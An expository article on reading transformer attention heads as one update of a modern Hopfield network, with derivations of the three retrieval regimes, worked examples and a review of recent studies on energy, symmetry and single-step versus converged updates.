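# Classifying trained attention heads by Hopfield retrieval regime

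## Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. For each word in a text, the head calculates a set of weights over the words available to it and returns a weighted average. Some heads put nearly all the weight on one word, while others spread it over the whole text. Modern Hopfield theory gives one way to describe this difference. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that a head's calculation has the same form as one step of an associative memory, a network that recovers stored items from incomplete cues. Such a memory can settle on a single item or on an average of some or all of them, and a trained model's heads can be sorted into retrieval regimes according to these outcomes.

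### Tokens, heads and attention weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the original encoder, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Each part has a residual connection, so the model adds the part's output to its input.

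The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head has three matrices, which training adjusts, and multiplies the token vectors by them to produce queries, keys and values. The query is the vector the head searches with, the keys are what it searches over, and the values are what it returns. For one query, the head takes the dot product with every key and divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns these scores s₁, …, s_N into attention weights:

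p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. They grow exponentially with the scores, so a key that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and a key that scores 5 higher gets almost 150 times. The head's output for that query is the weighted average of the values.

Dividing the scores by √d_k keeps them in a usable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls. Their model had eight heads per layer with d_k = 64. The model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix to bring it back to the width of the token vectors.

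### BERT, GPT-style models and vision transformers

Researchers have examined trained heads from three families of transformer. The heads all follow the same formula, but the families differ in the kind of token they use and in which keys a query can attend to.

BERT is a language model from Google in which every token can attend to every other, to its left and to its right. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a placeholder, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. Every input begins with a classification token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the sequence, and a separator token divides sentences. BERT-base, the smaller published version, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Its token vectors have 768 entries, 64 for each head.

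GPT-style models predict the next token, so a query must not attend to later tokens. A causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. The first token can therefore attend only to its own key, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred keys. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT for comparison, and described the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the mask. Later GPT models are far larger; GPT-3, the subject of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters.

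The vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and feeds them to a standard transformer encoder as tokens. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² patches, so a 512-pixel square with 16-pixel patches gives 1,024. The model adds a classification token at the front, as BERT does, and has no causal mask. It also adds a learned vector for each position. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about where patches lie in two dimensions, so the model has to learn the image's layout from data. ViT-Base takes its 12 layers, 12 heads and 768-entry vectors from BERT-base.

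### From binary memories to a continuous one

An associative memory finds an item from a piece of the item itself, whereas an ordinary computer memory uses an address. John Hopfield described an associative memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), a network that recovers an entire memory from any sufficiently large part of it.

The network has d neurons, each with the value +1 or −1. Its current state is a vector ξ, and its memories are N patterns x₁, …, x_N of the same length. Up to a constant, its energy is

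E = −½ Σ_i (x_iᵀξ)²

where x_iᵀξ is the dot product of pattern i with the state. The energy is low when the state matches a stored pattern closely. Recall proceeds one neuron at a time: the network adds up the weighted inputs to a neuron and gives the neuron the sign of that sum. Each flip lowers the energy, and since the network has only finitely many states it must come to rest. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, ran a simulation with 18 random patterns in 400 neurons. Starting from one pattern with 28% of its bits flipped, the network recovered the original completely.

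Recall can also end in the wrong place, because superimposing many patterns creates low-energy states that are blends of several memories or resemble none of them. For random patterns the classical network breaks down at about 0.14 patterns per neuron, a figure that Dehghani credits to later work by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky and not to the 1982 paper. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, put the trouble down to the shape of the energy, which falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so that several memories contribute about equally. They replaced the square with a general function F:

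E = −Σ_i F(x_iᵀξ)

With F(z) = zⁿ, a higher power n makes a close match count for much more than many weak ones. Suppose a network of d neurons starts at one of its N stored patterns and a single neuron flips. The pattern's own term changes by about 2n·dⁿ⁻¹, while the random interference from the other patterns has a variance proportional to N·dⁿ⁻¹. Interference therefore stays small relative to that change until N approaches the order of dⁿ⁻¹. For n = 2 this is the old linear limit, and for n = 3 the number of patterns can grow with the square of the number of neurons. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) gives the general rule that sharper energy peaks around the memories allow a larger capacity. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) used F(z) = exp(z) in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* and proved that the capacity is then exponential in the number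 of neurons.

All these networks have binary states, which do not fit into a deep network because training by gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore built a version whose patterns and state are vectors of real numbers.

### The energy and the update rule

The continuous network has the energy

E = −lse(β, Xᵀξ) + ½ξᵀξ + constant

Here ξ is the state, a vector with d entries, and X is the matrix whose N columns are the stored patterns x₁, …, x_N. Xᵀξ is then the list of dot products between the state and each pattern. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that multiplies these dot products, and lse is the log-sum-exp function, a smooth stand-in for the maximum:

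lse(β, z) = (1/β) log Σ_i exp(βz_i)

The constant is (1/β) log N + ½M², where M is the length of the longest pattern, and it serves only to keep the energy from going below zero. The term ½ξᵀξ, half the squared length of the state, is new. It prevents a continuous state from lowering −lse indefinitely by growing. Binary states don't need this term because their length is fixed.

When all patterns have the same length, the energy takes a form that is easier to picture:

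E = −(1/β) log [ (1/N) Σ_i exp(−½β‖x_i − ξ‖²) ]

Each pattern contributes a bump centred on itself, and the energy is low wherever the sum of the bumps is large, either close to one pattern or among several neighbouring ones. A larger β makes the bumps narrower.

To lower the energy, the network replaces its state by

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The update compares the state ξ with every pattern, turns the comparisons into weights, and moves the state to the weighted average of the patterns. The gradient of the energy is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ), so the update is one step of gradient descent with step size 1. Its fixed points are the states where the gradient is zero.

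For example, suppose the patterns are (2, 0) and (0, 2), β = 1, and the starting state is (1, 0.5). The dot products are 2 and 1, the softmax weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the new state is about (1.46, 0.54). A second update raises the first weight to 0.86. Over these two updates, the energy falls from 1.00 to 0.84 and then to 0.71. With further updates, the weights converge to about 0.98 and 0.02, and the state ends close to the first pattern but not exactly on it.

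A step of fixed size could in principle overshoot and raise the energy. Ramsauer and colleagues rule this out with an argument known as the concave-convex procedure. The energy is the sum of a bowl-shaped term, ½ξᵀξ, and the term −lse, which is concave, meaning that its graph never rises above any of its tangent planes. Suppose the current state is ξ_t. Replace −lse by its tangent plane at ξ_t and leave the bowl as it is. The result is a simpler function, Ê, which equals E at ξ_t and is nowhere below it. Ê is itself a plain quadratic bowl, and its lowest point is X softmax(βXᵀξ_t), precisely where the update moves the state. So

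E(ξ_{t+1}) ≤ Ê(ξ_{t+1}) ≤ Ê(ξ_t) = E(ξ_t)

Because Ê is quadratic, each update lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance the state moves. The energy cannot fall below zero, so these distances must converge to zero.

The convergence theorem builds on this. From any starting state, repeated updates bring the energy to its value at some stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. Any state that the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to is also a stationary point. If only finitely many stationary points share that energy, the state itself converges to one of them. The end point may not be useful, however. It may be a saddle, as in the example above when the state starts at (1, 1), halfway between the patterns, where both weights are 0.5 and the state never moves. It also need not be near any one pattern, because averages over several or all of the patterns can be fixed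 points.

### Matching the update to an attention head

The softmax in the update rule already looks like attention, and the correspondence is exact once the symbols have their counterparts.

| Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| stored patterns x_i, the columns of X | keys |
| number of patterns N | number of keys the query can reach |
| state ξ before the update | query |
| inverse temperature β | 1/√d_k |
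| softmax(βXᵀξ) | attention weights |
| new state, an average of patterns | the same average taken over keys |

For a head with 64-dimensional keys, as in BERT-base, β is 1/8. The memory's patterns are the keys of the current input, so each new sentence or image replaces them. In BERT and vision transformers, all queries in a sequence search the same patterns. Under a causal mask, each position has its own memory, which contains one more pattern than the previous position's.

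Only the last row of the table is not an exact match, because a real head averages values rather than keys. Ramsauer and colleagues account for this by multiplying the retrieved average by another matrix, which makes each value a linear function of its key. A standard transformer instead computes values directly from the token vectors. In BERT-base, each head projects the 768-dimensional token vectors to 64 dimensions for keys and separately to 64 for values, so a value can carry information that is absent from its key. This doesn't affect the attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys. But the head's output is no longer a new state in the space of the patterns, and the energy theorem does not apply to it.

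The residual connection is another departure from the idealised memory. A Hopfield network replaces its state with the retrieved average, whereas a transformer combines the head's output with that of the other heads and adds the result to the token's existing vector. The feed-forward network and the normalisation steps alter the vector again before the next layer turns it into a query. That layer has different matrices and therefore different keys, which amounts to a different memory with a different energy. The convergence theorem holds for repeated updates with X and β fixed, and it does not imply that an energy falls from layer to layer. Dehghani therefore accepts that attention is a modern Hopfield update, but not that a transformer is Hopfield's 1982 network.

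Finally, a transformer runs each layer once, so a head takes only a single step from its query. In the two-pattern example, that step would blend the patterns with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, although the fixed point is almost identical to the first pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that one update is typically enough, because they prove that it lands very close to the fixed point when the retrieved pattern is well separated from all the others. Whether the keys and queries of trained heads meet this condition has to be measured.

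## The three kinds of fixed point

At a fixed point, the state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, and comparing that average with every pattern gives the same weights again. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three cases by where the fixed point lies:

- **Global averaging:** the fixed point lies near the mean of all N patterns, and every weight is close to 1/N.
- **Metastable state:** the fixed point lies near the mean of a group of similar patterns that is well separated from the rest, and the group holds almost all the weight.
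- **Single-pattern retrieval:** the fixed point lies close to one pattern, whose weight is close to 1.

"Metastable" has other meanings in related fields. Physicists use it for a state that lasts a long time without being the most stable one, and some work on transformers uses it for clusters of tokens that persist across layers.

The inverse temperature β has a large influence on which case occurs. For a given state ξ, the softmax weights are the ones that maximise

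Σ_i p_i x_iᵀξ + H(p)/β, where H(p) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The sum on the left is largest when all the weight is on the pattern that best matches the state. H is the entropy of the weights. It reaches its maximum, ln N, when the weights are all equal, and is zero when one pattern has all the weight. A small β makes the entropy term dominate and spreads the weights out, while a large β favours the best match.

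### Conditions for each case

All three existence proofs use the same argument. Suppose the update keeps every state in some region inside that region, and brings any two of them closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates must then converge to a single fixed point in the region, a result known as Banach's fixed-point theorem. To find out whether states move closer together, Ramsauer and colleagues use the Jacobian of the update, the matrix that describes how a small change in the old state alters the new one:

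J = β Var_p(x)

Here Var_p(x) is the covariance matrix of the patterns when pattern i has probability p_i. If the largest eigenvalue of J stays below 1 throughout the region, the update shrinks distances there. So the patterns that share the weight must lie close together, on a scale of about 1/√β. This can happen because all the patterns are close to each other, because a tight group has nearly all the weight, or because one pattern has nearly all of it, which leaves almost no spread.

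For **global averaging**, let m be the mean of all patterns and m_max the distance from m to the farthest of them. The condition is

β m_max² < 1

The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix can't exceed m_max², whatever the weights are, so there is only one fixed point and every starting state leads to it. This alone does not place it near the mean. A further bound does so when β and the mean are small: no weight at the fixed point can exceed (1/N) exp(2β m_max(m_max + ‖m‖)). If the mean is zero, it is itself the fixed point. (The paper's main text cites Lemma A7 for this case, but the condition is in Lemma A3.)

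For **single-pattern retrieval**, which is the subject of Lemma A7, the condition concerns the separation Δ_i, a pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. With M the length of the longest pattern, it is

Δ_i ≥ 2/(βN) + (1/β) ln(2(N − 1)NβM²)

A fixed point then lies within 1/(βNM) of the pattern, and every state within that distance of the pattern converges to the fixed point. This holds because the other patterns' weights fall exponentially with βΔ_i. The required separation depends on the number of patterns mainly through a logarithm, so a memory with many more patterns needs only a little more separation. *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (Widrich, Schäfl et al., 2020) uses this inequality to define a well-separated pattern.

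For a **metastable state**, take a group of l patterns. Now let m be the mean of the group, m_max the distance from m to the group's farthest member, and Δ_m the dot product of m with itself minus its largest dot product with a pattern outside the group. Lemma A12 requires a tight group,

β m_max² < 1

and a group that is far enough from everything else:

Δ_m ≥ 2M/(βm_max) + (1/β) ln[4β(N − l)M² / (1 − βm_max²)]

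A fixed point then lies within 1/(βm_max) of the group's mean. Even a state that starts exactly on one of the group's patterns can drift to this fixed point.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a fixed point may exist even when its condition fails. Some cases meet none of the conditions. The energy can also have more minima than there are stored patterns, so a fixed point need not fit neatly into one of the three descriptions.

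### An example with four patterns

Take four patterns of length 1 in the plane:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.96, 0.28), C = (−1, 0), D = (0, −1)

Patterns A and B are similar, with an angle of about 16° between them. C points the opposite way from A, and D is at right angles to A. If the state starts at A, its dot products with A, B, C and D are 1, 0.96, −1 and 0.

With β = 10, the softmax receives 10, 9.6, −10 and 0. A gets a weight of 0.60, B gets 0.40, and C and D get practically none, so the new state is about (0.984, 0.112). This state is almost equally similar to A and B, with dot products of 0.984 and 0.976, so the second update gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and moves the state to (0.981, 0.134). After a third update the weights are 0.504 and 0.496. The state started at the stored pattern A and is settling at (0.98, 0.14), the average of A and B.

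The table shows what happens at other values of β, always starting from A. The weights are in the order A, B, C, D, rounded to two decimals.

| β | Weights in the first update | Weights at the fixed point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.24, 0.25 | global averaging |
| 1 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.12, 0.23 | in between |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.44, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.01, 0.07 | mostly A and B |
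| 10 | 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | metastable state |
| 40 | 0.83, 0.17, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | metastable state |
| 60 | 0.92, 0.08, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.17, 0, 0 | in between |
| 200 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | single-pattern retrieval |

The example also shows that a memory can be well inside a regime without meeting the condition that guarantees it. For these patterns, the condition for a single global fixed point holds for β up to 0.64. The condition for a metastable state of A and B holds from about β = 18 to just below 50, although the table has a clear metastable state at β = 10. The condition for retrieving A holds only from about β = 230, although A already has 99.97% of the weight at β = 200.

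### A regime belongs to a head on an input

At β = 10, a state that starts at C stays at C. The separation of C is 1, and the condition for single-pattern retrieval requires only 0.60. So the same four patterns with the same β have both a metastable state and a retrievable single pattern, and the starting state determines which one the network converges to. Two queries in the same sentence can therefore be in different regimes within one attention head.

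The weights depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as on β. If the patterns and the state all become r times as long, every dot product grows by a factor of r². Doubling all the lengths at β = 20 therefore has the same effect on the weights as raising β to 80, which is enough to give A and B separate fixed points. When patterns differ in length, the network may be unable to retrieve a shorter one. With (1, 0) and (2, 0) in memory, a state at (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 2 with them, so the longer pattern gets more weight. The separation of (1, 0) is negative, and no increase in β will make the network retrieve it.

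The fixed points also depend on the angles between patterns and the number of patterns. Halving the angle between A and B would raise the β needed to give them separate fixed points from 50 to about 200. At β = 10, one copy of D hardly disturbs a state at C because it has only e⁻¹⁰ times the weight of C, but about 22,000 copies would together match C's weight.

In a standard head with 64-dimensional keys, β is always 1/8. If all its keys had length 1, none could be more than 2 away from their mean, so β m_max² would be at most 0.5 and there would be only one fixed point, whatever the angles between the keys. For such a head to have several fixed points, some of its keys must lie at least 2.8 from the mean. Training can move keys that far by changing the matrices that produce them, but the keys also depend on the input tokens. A regime is therefore a property of a head on a particular input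 and query. Labelling a head as a whole requires summarising over many inputs and queries, as the four operating classes do.

A trained head also has separate matrices for queries and keys, so a query can be much longer than any key. Suppose β is 0.1 in the example and the query is (100, 0). The first update gives A and B weights of 0.60 and 0.40, the same as at β = 10. But the new state has a length of only about 1, and further updates take it to the global average. The weights of a single attention step can therefore look like those of a metastable state even when the memory has no such state.

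### Are the boundaries sharp?

In a single attention step, the weights change gradually because they are smooth functions of β. The table's column for the first update doesn't show where one regime ends and another begins.

Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, use the entropy of the weights to locate the transition. They hold the state fixed, write e_i for its dot product with pattern i, and show that

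dH/dβ = −β Var_p(e)

The variance can't be negative, so the entropy never rises as β increases. The slope is zero at β = 0 because of the factor β, and it returns to zero at very large β because all the weight is on one pattern, which leaves no variance. The entropy falls fastest somewhere in between, at an inflection point that Alswaidan and Varner call β* and take as the boundary between diffuse attention and retrieval.

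For random unit-length patterns in d dimensions, the dot products have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the softmax starts to discriminate strongly when β is around √d. This predicts a transition near 8 for 16 patterns in 64 dimensions, and Alswaidan and Varner saw a smooth transition centred between about 5 and 10 in a simulation. Unlike an attention head, their simulation adds random noise at every update, but the entropy formula does not depend on the noise. The prediction was less accurate for real data. For 68 related protein sequences in 59 dimensions, √d is 7.68 but the measured β* was 3.85. Alswaidan and Varner attribute the difference to the parts the sequences share, which make the dot products vary more than they would for random patterns.

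In standard attention, the random queries and keys that motivate dividing by √d_k are about √d_k long, so their scaled dot products are the same as for unit vectors with β = √d_k. The usual scaling therefore puts random queries and keys close to the transition, where moderate changes in length or angle can move a head to either side of it.

However, a single β* is a poor summary when the patterns form clusters. In the four-pattern example, with the state held at A, the entropy falls fastest near β = 0.9, as C and D lose their weight. It then levels off near ln 2, the entropy of an even split between two patterns, and falls steeply again around β = 39, where A and B separate.

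The number of fixed points, however, does change at an exact value. When two patterns have equal length and the others have negligible weight, the midpoint between them is stable only while β times their squared distance is below 4. For A and B, the squared distance is 0.08, so the limit is β = 50. Above it, the midpoint becomes a saddle and two new fixed points appear, one on the side of each pattern. They start at the midpoint and move apart continuously as β increases, so what the network returns still changes gradually. At each new fixed point, the nearer pattern has 83% of the weight when β = 60 and 98% when β = 100.

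According to Alswaidan and Varner, the energy has only one basin if β times the squared largest singular value of X is less than 2. In the example, this condition holds up to β = 0.68, close to the limit of 0.64 from the condition for global averaging.

Very large memories may behave differently. Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, study a softmax memory at a positive temperature, with random Gaussian patterns whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Temperature adds random fluctuations, and the preferred state has the lowest free energy, a quantity that balances energy against entropy. They find separate phases, like those of a physical material, and heating destabilises retrieval through discrete reassignments of attention rather than gradually. They also find that a typical pattern is never the preferred state, because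 rare patterns of unusual length have a lower free energy. The network can still retrieve typical patterns, but only as metastable states in the physicist's sense.

This result is hard to apply to a trained head, which has no thermal noise, takes one step, and attends over a limited number of keys that are far from random. The smooth picture is more relevant to such a head, and any cut-off between regimes is partly a matter of convention.

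### How gradients depend on the regime

The regime also affects how easily a head can learn. The gradients that adjust its query and key matrices pass through the softmax. The Jacobian of the softmax describes how the weights respond to small changes in the dot products:

J_s = β(diag(p) − ppᵀ)

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal. If k ≥ 2 patterns share the weight equally, the largest eigenvalue of J_s is β/k. For two patterns this is β/2, which Ramsauer and colleagues prove is the highest value possible. For 100 patterns it is β/100, and if one pattern has all the weight, J_s is zero. For a given β, the weights are therefore most sensitive in small metastable states, less sensitive under global averaging, and hardly sensitive at all when the head retrieves a single pattern.

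Metastable states do not always give the largest gradients. The Jacobian of the whole update, J = X J_s Xᵀ = β Var_p(x), also depends on how far apart the patterns are. If the patterns in a group are nearly identical, shifting weight between them barely changes the average. Ramsauer and colleagues note that the variance is therefore small when a few similar patterns share the weight. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of J at the fixed point is about 0.07 for β = 0.1, 0.2 for β = 10 and 0.005 for β = 200. It peaks at 1 around β = 50, where the midpoint between A and B loses its stability. The update in this example is thus most sensitive at the edge of the metastable regime and much less sensitive in the middle.

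The result for single-pattern retrieval is more general. If the largest weight is at least 1 − ε, with ε no more than 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of J is below 2βNM²ε, so it goes to zero as the weight approaches 1. Ramsauer and colleagues derive the query and key matrix gradients for a version of the update that applies a further matrix to the output, as a transformer does. Both gradients contain J as a factor. In a standard head, which averages values, the covariance between values and keys replaces the covariance of the keys, and it also vanishes. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one key therefore receives very little signal to change where it attends. It can still learn what to return, because the gradient for the value matrix depends on the attention weights, and the weight on the retrieved token is close to 1.

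## Whether a trained head moves towards a fixed point

Ramsauer and colleagues define the three regimes by where repeated updates end. A trained head makes only one update, and its attention weights come from that update. To conclude from weights that look like a certain regime that the head operates in that regime, one needs two premises:

- **The energy premise:** the head's update lowers an energy, so repeating it would lead to a fixed point.
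- **The one-step premise:** one update from the query already lands near that fixed point, so the first weights resemble the final ones.

If both conditions hold, a head with nearly all its weight on one key is retrieving a single pattern. If either fails, a head can have the same weights even though its fixed point is of another kind or repeated updates never settle.

### Why a standard head lacks an energy

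The update that lowers the Hopfield energy compares the state with the same patterns it averages, because the pattern matrix X appears in both steps when one differentiates the energy's log-sum-exp term. One can still treat the keys of any trained head as stored patterns and calculate the energy they define, with the query as a valid starting state. But a head averages values instead of keys, so its update is not the one that lowers this energy.

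To find out what would give the head its own energy, it helps to write the scores in terms of the token vectors. Before scaling, the score between tokens x_i and x_j is x_iᵀWx_j, where W is the query matrix times the transposed key matrix. D'Amico and Negri (2024), in *Self-attention as an attractor network*, give each token a separate energy. With the factor β included, it is

e_i = −(1/β) log Σ_{j≠i} exp(βx_iᵀWx_j)

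With the other tokens fixed, e_i falls fastest in the direction Σ_j p_jWx_j. The head's output has this form if each token's value is Wx_j. Training would therefore have to keep the product of the value and output matrices equal to W, but standard transformers learn these matrices separately.

Self-attention has a further problem, because every token supplies both a query and a key. When token j moves, the energy of token i changes too, so every token can take a step that lowers its own energy while the total rises. To lower the total, each token's update needs an extra term that depends on how strongly the other tokens attend to it. A standard head does not compute this term, and under a causal mask it could not, because the tokens that attend to a given token come later in the text and pass no information back to it. Cross-attention avoids the problem by taking its keys from a second sequence,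 which the update leaves unchanged. D'Amico and Negri accept that cross-attention, but not self-attention, can be written as a Hopfield network.

Some restricted forms of self-attention do have a shared energy. According to Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, the usual proofs assume symmetric weight matrices, a single head and infinitely small steps. Symmetry matters because of the reciprocal influence between tokens. Take the energy

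E = −Σ_{i,j} exp(βx_iᵀWx_j)

If W is symmetric, the downhill direction for token i is a positive multiple of Σ_j p_jWx_j, the output of a head with values Wx_j. If the query and key matrices give an asymmetric W, the downhill direction also contains terms in Wᵀ, which attention does not compute. Tomihari and Karakida propose looser conditions that allow an asymmetric W and several heads. Even under these conditions, the query and key matrices determine the value matrix.

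Without an energy function, repeated updates may never settle. Suppose the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), β = 10, and each value is its key rotated 90° counterclockwise. A query at (1, 0) puts 99.99% of its weight on the first key and returns almost exactly (0, 1). Using each output as the next query gives approximately (−1, 0), (0, −1), then (1, 0) again. The weights look like single-pattern retrieval at every step, but the state keeps cycling through the four keys.

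Tomihari and Karakida found a less extreme version of this behaviour in models that apply self-attention repeatedly. The best-performing models had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero. This exponent is the average rate at which nearby states move apart (negative if they move together), so these models operate near the border between convergence and instability.

### Query-key symmetry in trained models

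Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how close W is to symmetric in many trained models. Their score compares the squared sizes of W's symmetric and antisymmetric parts. It is positive if the symmetric part is larger and negative if the antisymmetric part is larger. Before training, it is zero.

Encoders such as BERT and ModernBERT had higher symmetry scores than decoders such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. The same difference appeared in vision and audio models. Saponati and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. When token j helps to predict token i, the gradient step adds a multiple of x_ix_jᵀ to W. Training on masked words uses each pair of tokens in both directions, with roughly equal strength, so it also adds a similar multiple of x_jx_iᵀ. Next-token training uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones, and produces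 a few columns of W with very large norms. Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models from scratch, and the encoders were more symmetric than the decoders on all three text datasets. The late layers of the encoders became more symmetric than the early ones.

The energy premise is therefore further from holding in GPT-style models than in BERT, but the scores do not establish it for BERT either. A symmetric W gives an energy only if the values match it. The scores also describe whole layers rather than individual heads, because a layer's W is the sum of its heads' matrices. If two heads had the matrices M and Mᵀ, their sum would be perfectly symmetric even if M were not.

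### Hopfield networks with hidden neurons

A more general Hopfield network has a second set of neurons, one for each memory. These hidden neurons hold the scores and take time to respond to the state. If they respond instantly, which physicists call the adiabatic limit, they drop out of the equations and the update has the form of attention.

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, kept the delay. In their version, layer n applies the softmax to a hidden state h_n rather than directly to its scores s_n:

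h_n = α′h_{n−1} + (1 − α′)s_n

The hidden state is a moving average of the scores from all layers so far. When α′ = 0, scores from earlier layers have no influence, as in a standard transformer. A second parameter, α, sets how much of the old token vector the layer keeps.

Setting both parameters to 0.5 reduced the perplexity of GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103 from 22.87 to 20.70 (lower is better). A LLaMA-type model improved only from 14.49 to 14.29. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the accuracy of the largest vision transformer rose from 72.9% to 75.8%, but that of the smallest fell from 73.1% to 72.0%.

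These gains are not evidence that the models descend an energy. Masumura and Taki leave the two matrices connecting the visible and hidden neurons independent, and note that this violates the assumption under which the energy falls. Their model also makes regime labels harder to interpret, because a head's attention weights depend on the scores of earlier layers as well as on its current query and keys.

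### One step compared with convergence

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the one-step premise holds when the retrieved pattern is well separated from the others. Experiments with small memories show that it can fail badly otherwise.

In *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, Sargolzaei (2026) trained attention to identify a pattern from a noisy copy. The patterns were random vectors of length 1, and each query was one of them plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. An answer was correct if the output was closer to the original pattern than to any other. One model applied the update once, as a normal head does, and two others repeated it until it converged. The two converged models had the same accuracy in every setting, so the table gives them one column. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which uses the true patterns and noise level, gives an upper bound.

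| Patterns | Dimensions | σ | Chance (%) | One step (%) | Converged (%) | Bayes-optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 71.1 | 25.2 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 25.2 | 61.9 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 68.8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 12.1 | 45.3 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 46.5 | 6.7 | 58.1 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 26.1 | 6.7 | 32.6 |

Sargolzaei offers two reasons for the collapse. The first is that an update discards any part of the query at right angles to all the stored patterns. This is true, but the loss happens in the first step, so it cannot explain why one step does so much better than many. The second is that all queries in the same region converge to the same fixed point, which erases the differences between them. This convergence would not reduce accuracy to chance if each pattern had its own fixed point, since the network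 could still end at the right one. The converged accuracies don't change with the noise level or the training method, which suggests that the models returned the same state for every query, as a memory does under global averaging.

The weights in the first update can look like retrieval even when the fixed point is the global average. For σ = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal predictor is a softmax with β = 1/σ² = 4. Suppose there are 16 orthogonal patterns, which is nearly true of random vectors in 64 dimensions. If the state starts exactly on one pattern, that pattern gets a weight of 0.78 in the first update, then 0.59, 0.39 and 0.21 in the next three. The state ends at the average of all 16.

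With a much larger β, the first update would jump to the pattern most similar to the query and the state would stay there. Such a memory would identify the right pattern about as often as the Bayes-optimal predictor, so convergence need not fail on this task. Sargolzaei also trained the converged models to converge, either through 20 successive updates or with gradients calculated at the fixed point, so the experiment does not show what happens when a head trained for one step is applied repeatedly.

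There is also a theoretical reason to stop after one step. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) studied a layer that has to remove the noise from one vector, given many clean vectors from the same source. To minimise the mean squared error, the layer should return the average of all possible clean vectors, each weighted by its probability given the noisy one. For clean vectors on a sphere, they prove that one step of softmax attention with β = 1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance, approaches this average as the number of clean examples grows.

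That step is also a gradient step on a Hopfield energy whose stored patterns are the clean vectors. Further steps move the state towards a minimum of the energy, which may be one of the examples or a blend of them that matches nothing in the data. Smart and colleagues found that a single step gives a better answer than either kind of minimum. The formula is designed for an input with noise of variance σ², and the first step removes most of that noise, so a second step corrects for noise that is mostly gone.

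Training can find such a solution. In one task, the clean vectors came from a random 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space. The optimal linear layer's query-key and value matrices are multiples of the identity, and their scaling factors have a product of 1/3. Training reached a product of 0.327.

*Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) describes a case with the opposite mismatch. The memory stores noisy copies of a set of binary vectors, called archetypes, but not the archetypes themselves. The query is a new noisy copy. In a simulation with 4,000 neurons and 16 copies of each archetype, one attention step spread its weight over many copies, and their errors largely cancelled. When the copies agreed with their archetype in about 72% of positions, the output agreed with it in about 95%. Repeating the update moved the state to one of the stored copies, so the agreement fell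 back to about 72%.

The first weights in this simulation resemble those of a metastable state, but the network converges to a single pattern. Iteration does recover the archetype if the copies are good enough. Alemanno measures their quality by ρ = (1 − r²)/(Mr²), where M is the number of copies and r is the average correlation of a copy with its archetype. The archetype was a fixed point only up to a ρ of about 0.06, which means that 16 copies have to match it in about 86% of positions.

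Alemanno obtained this result with binary states, a sign function after each update and hand-set keys. Alemanno also trained a head to reconstruct the stored copies. The head learned keys close to those copies, but its β was 2.4 to 10 times the value that best recovered the archetypes, so it tended towards memorisation. Alemanno leaves open whether the same regimes appear in trained transformers.

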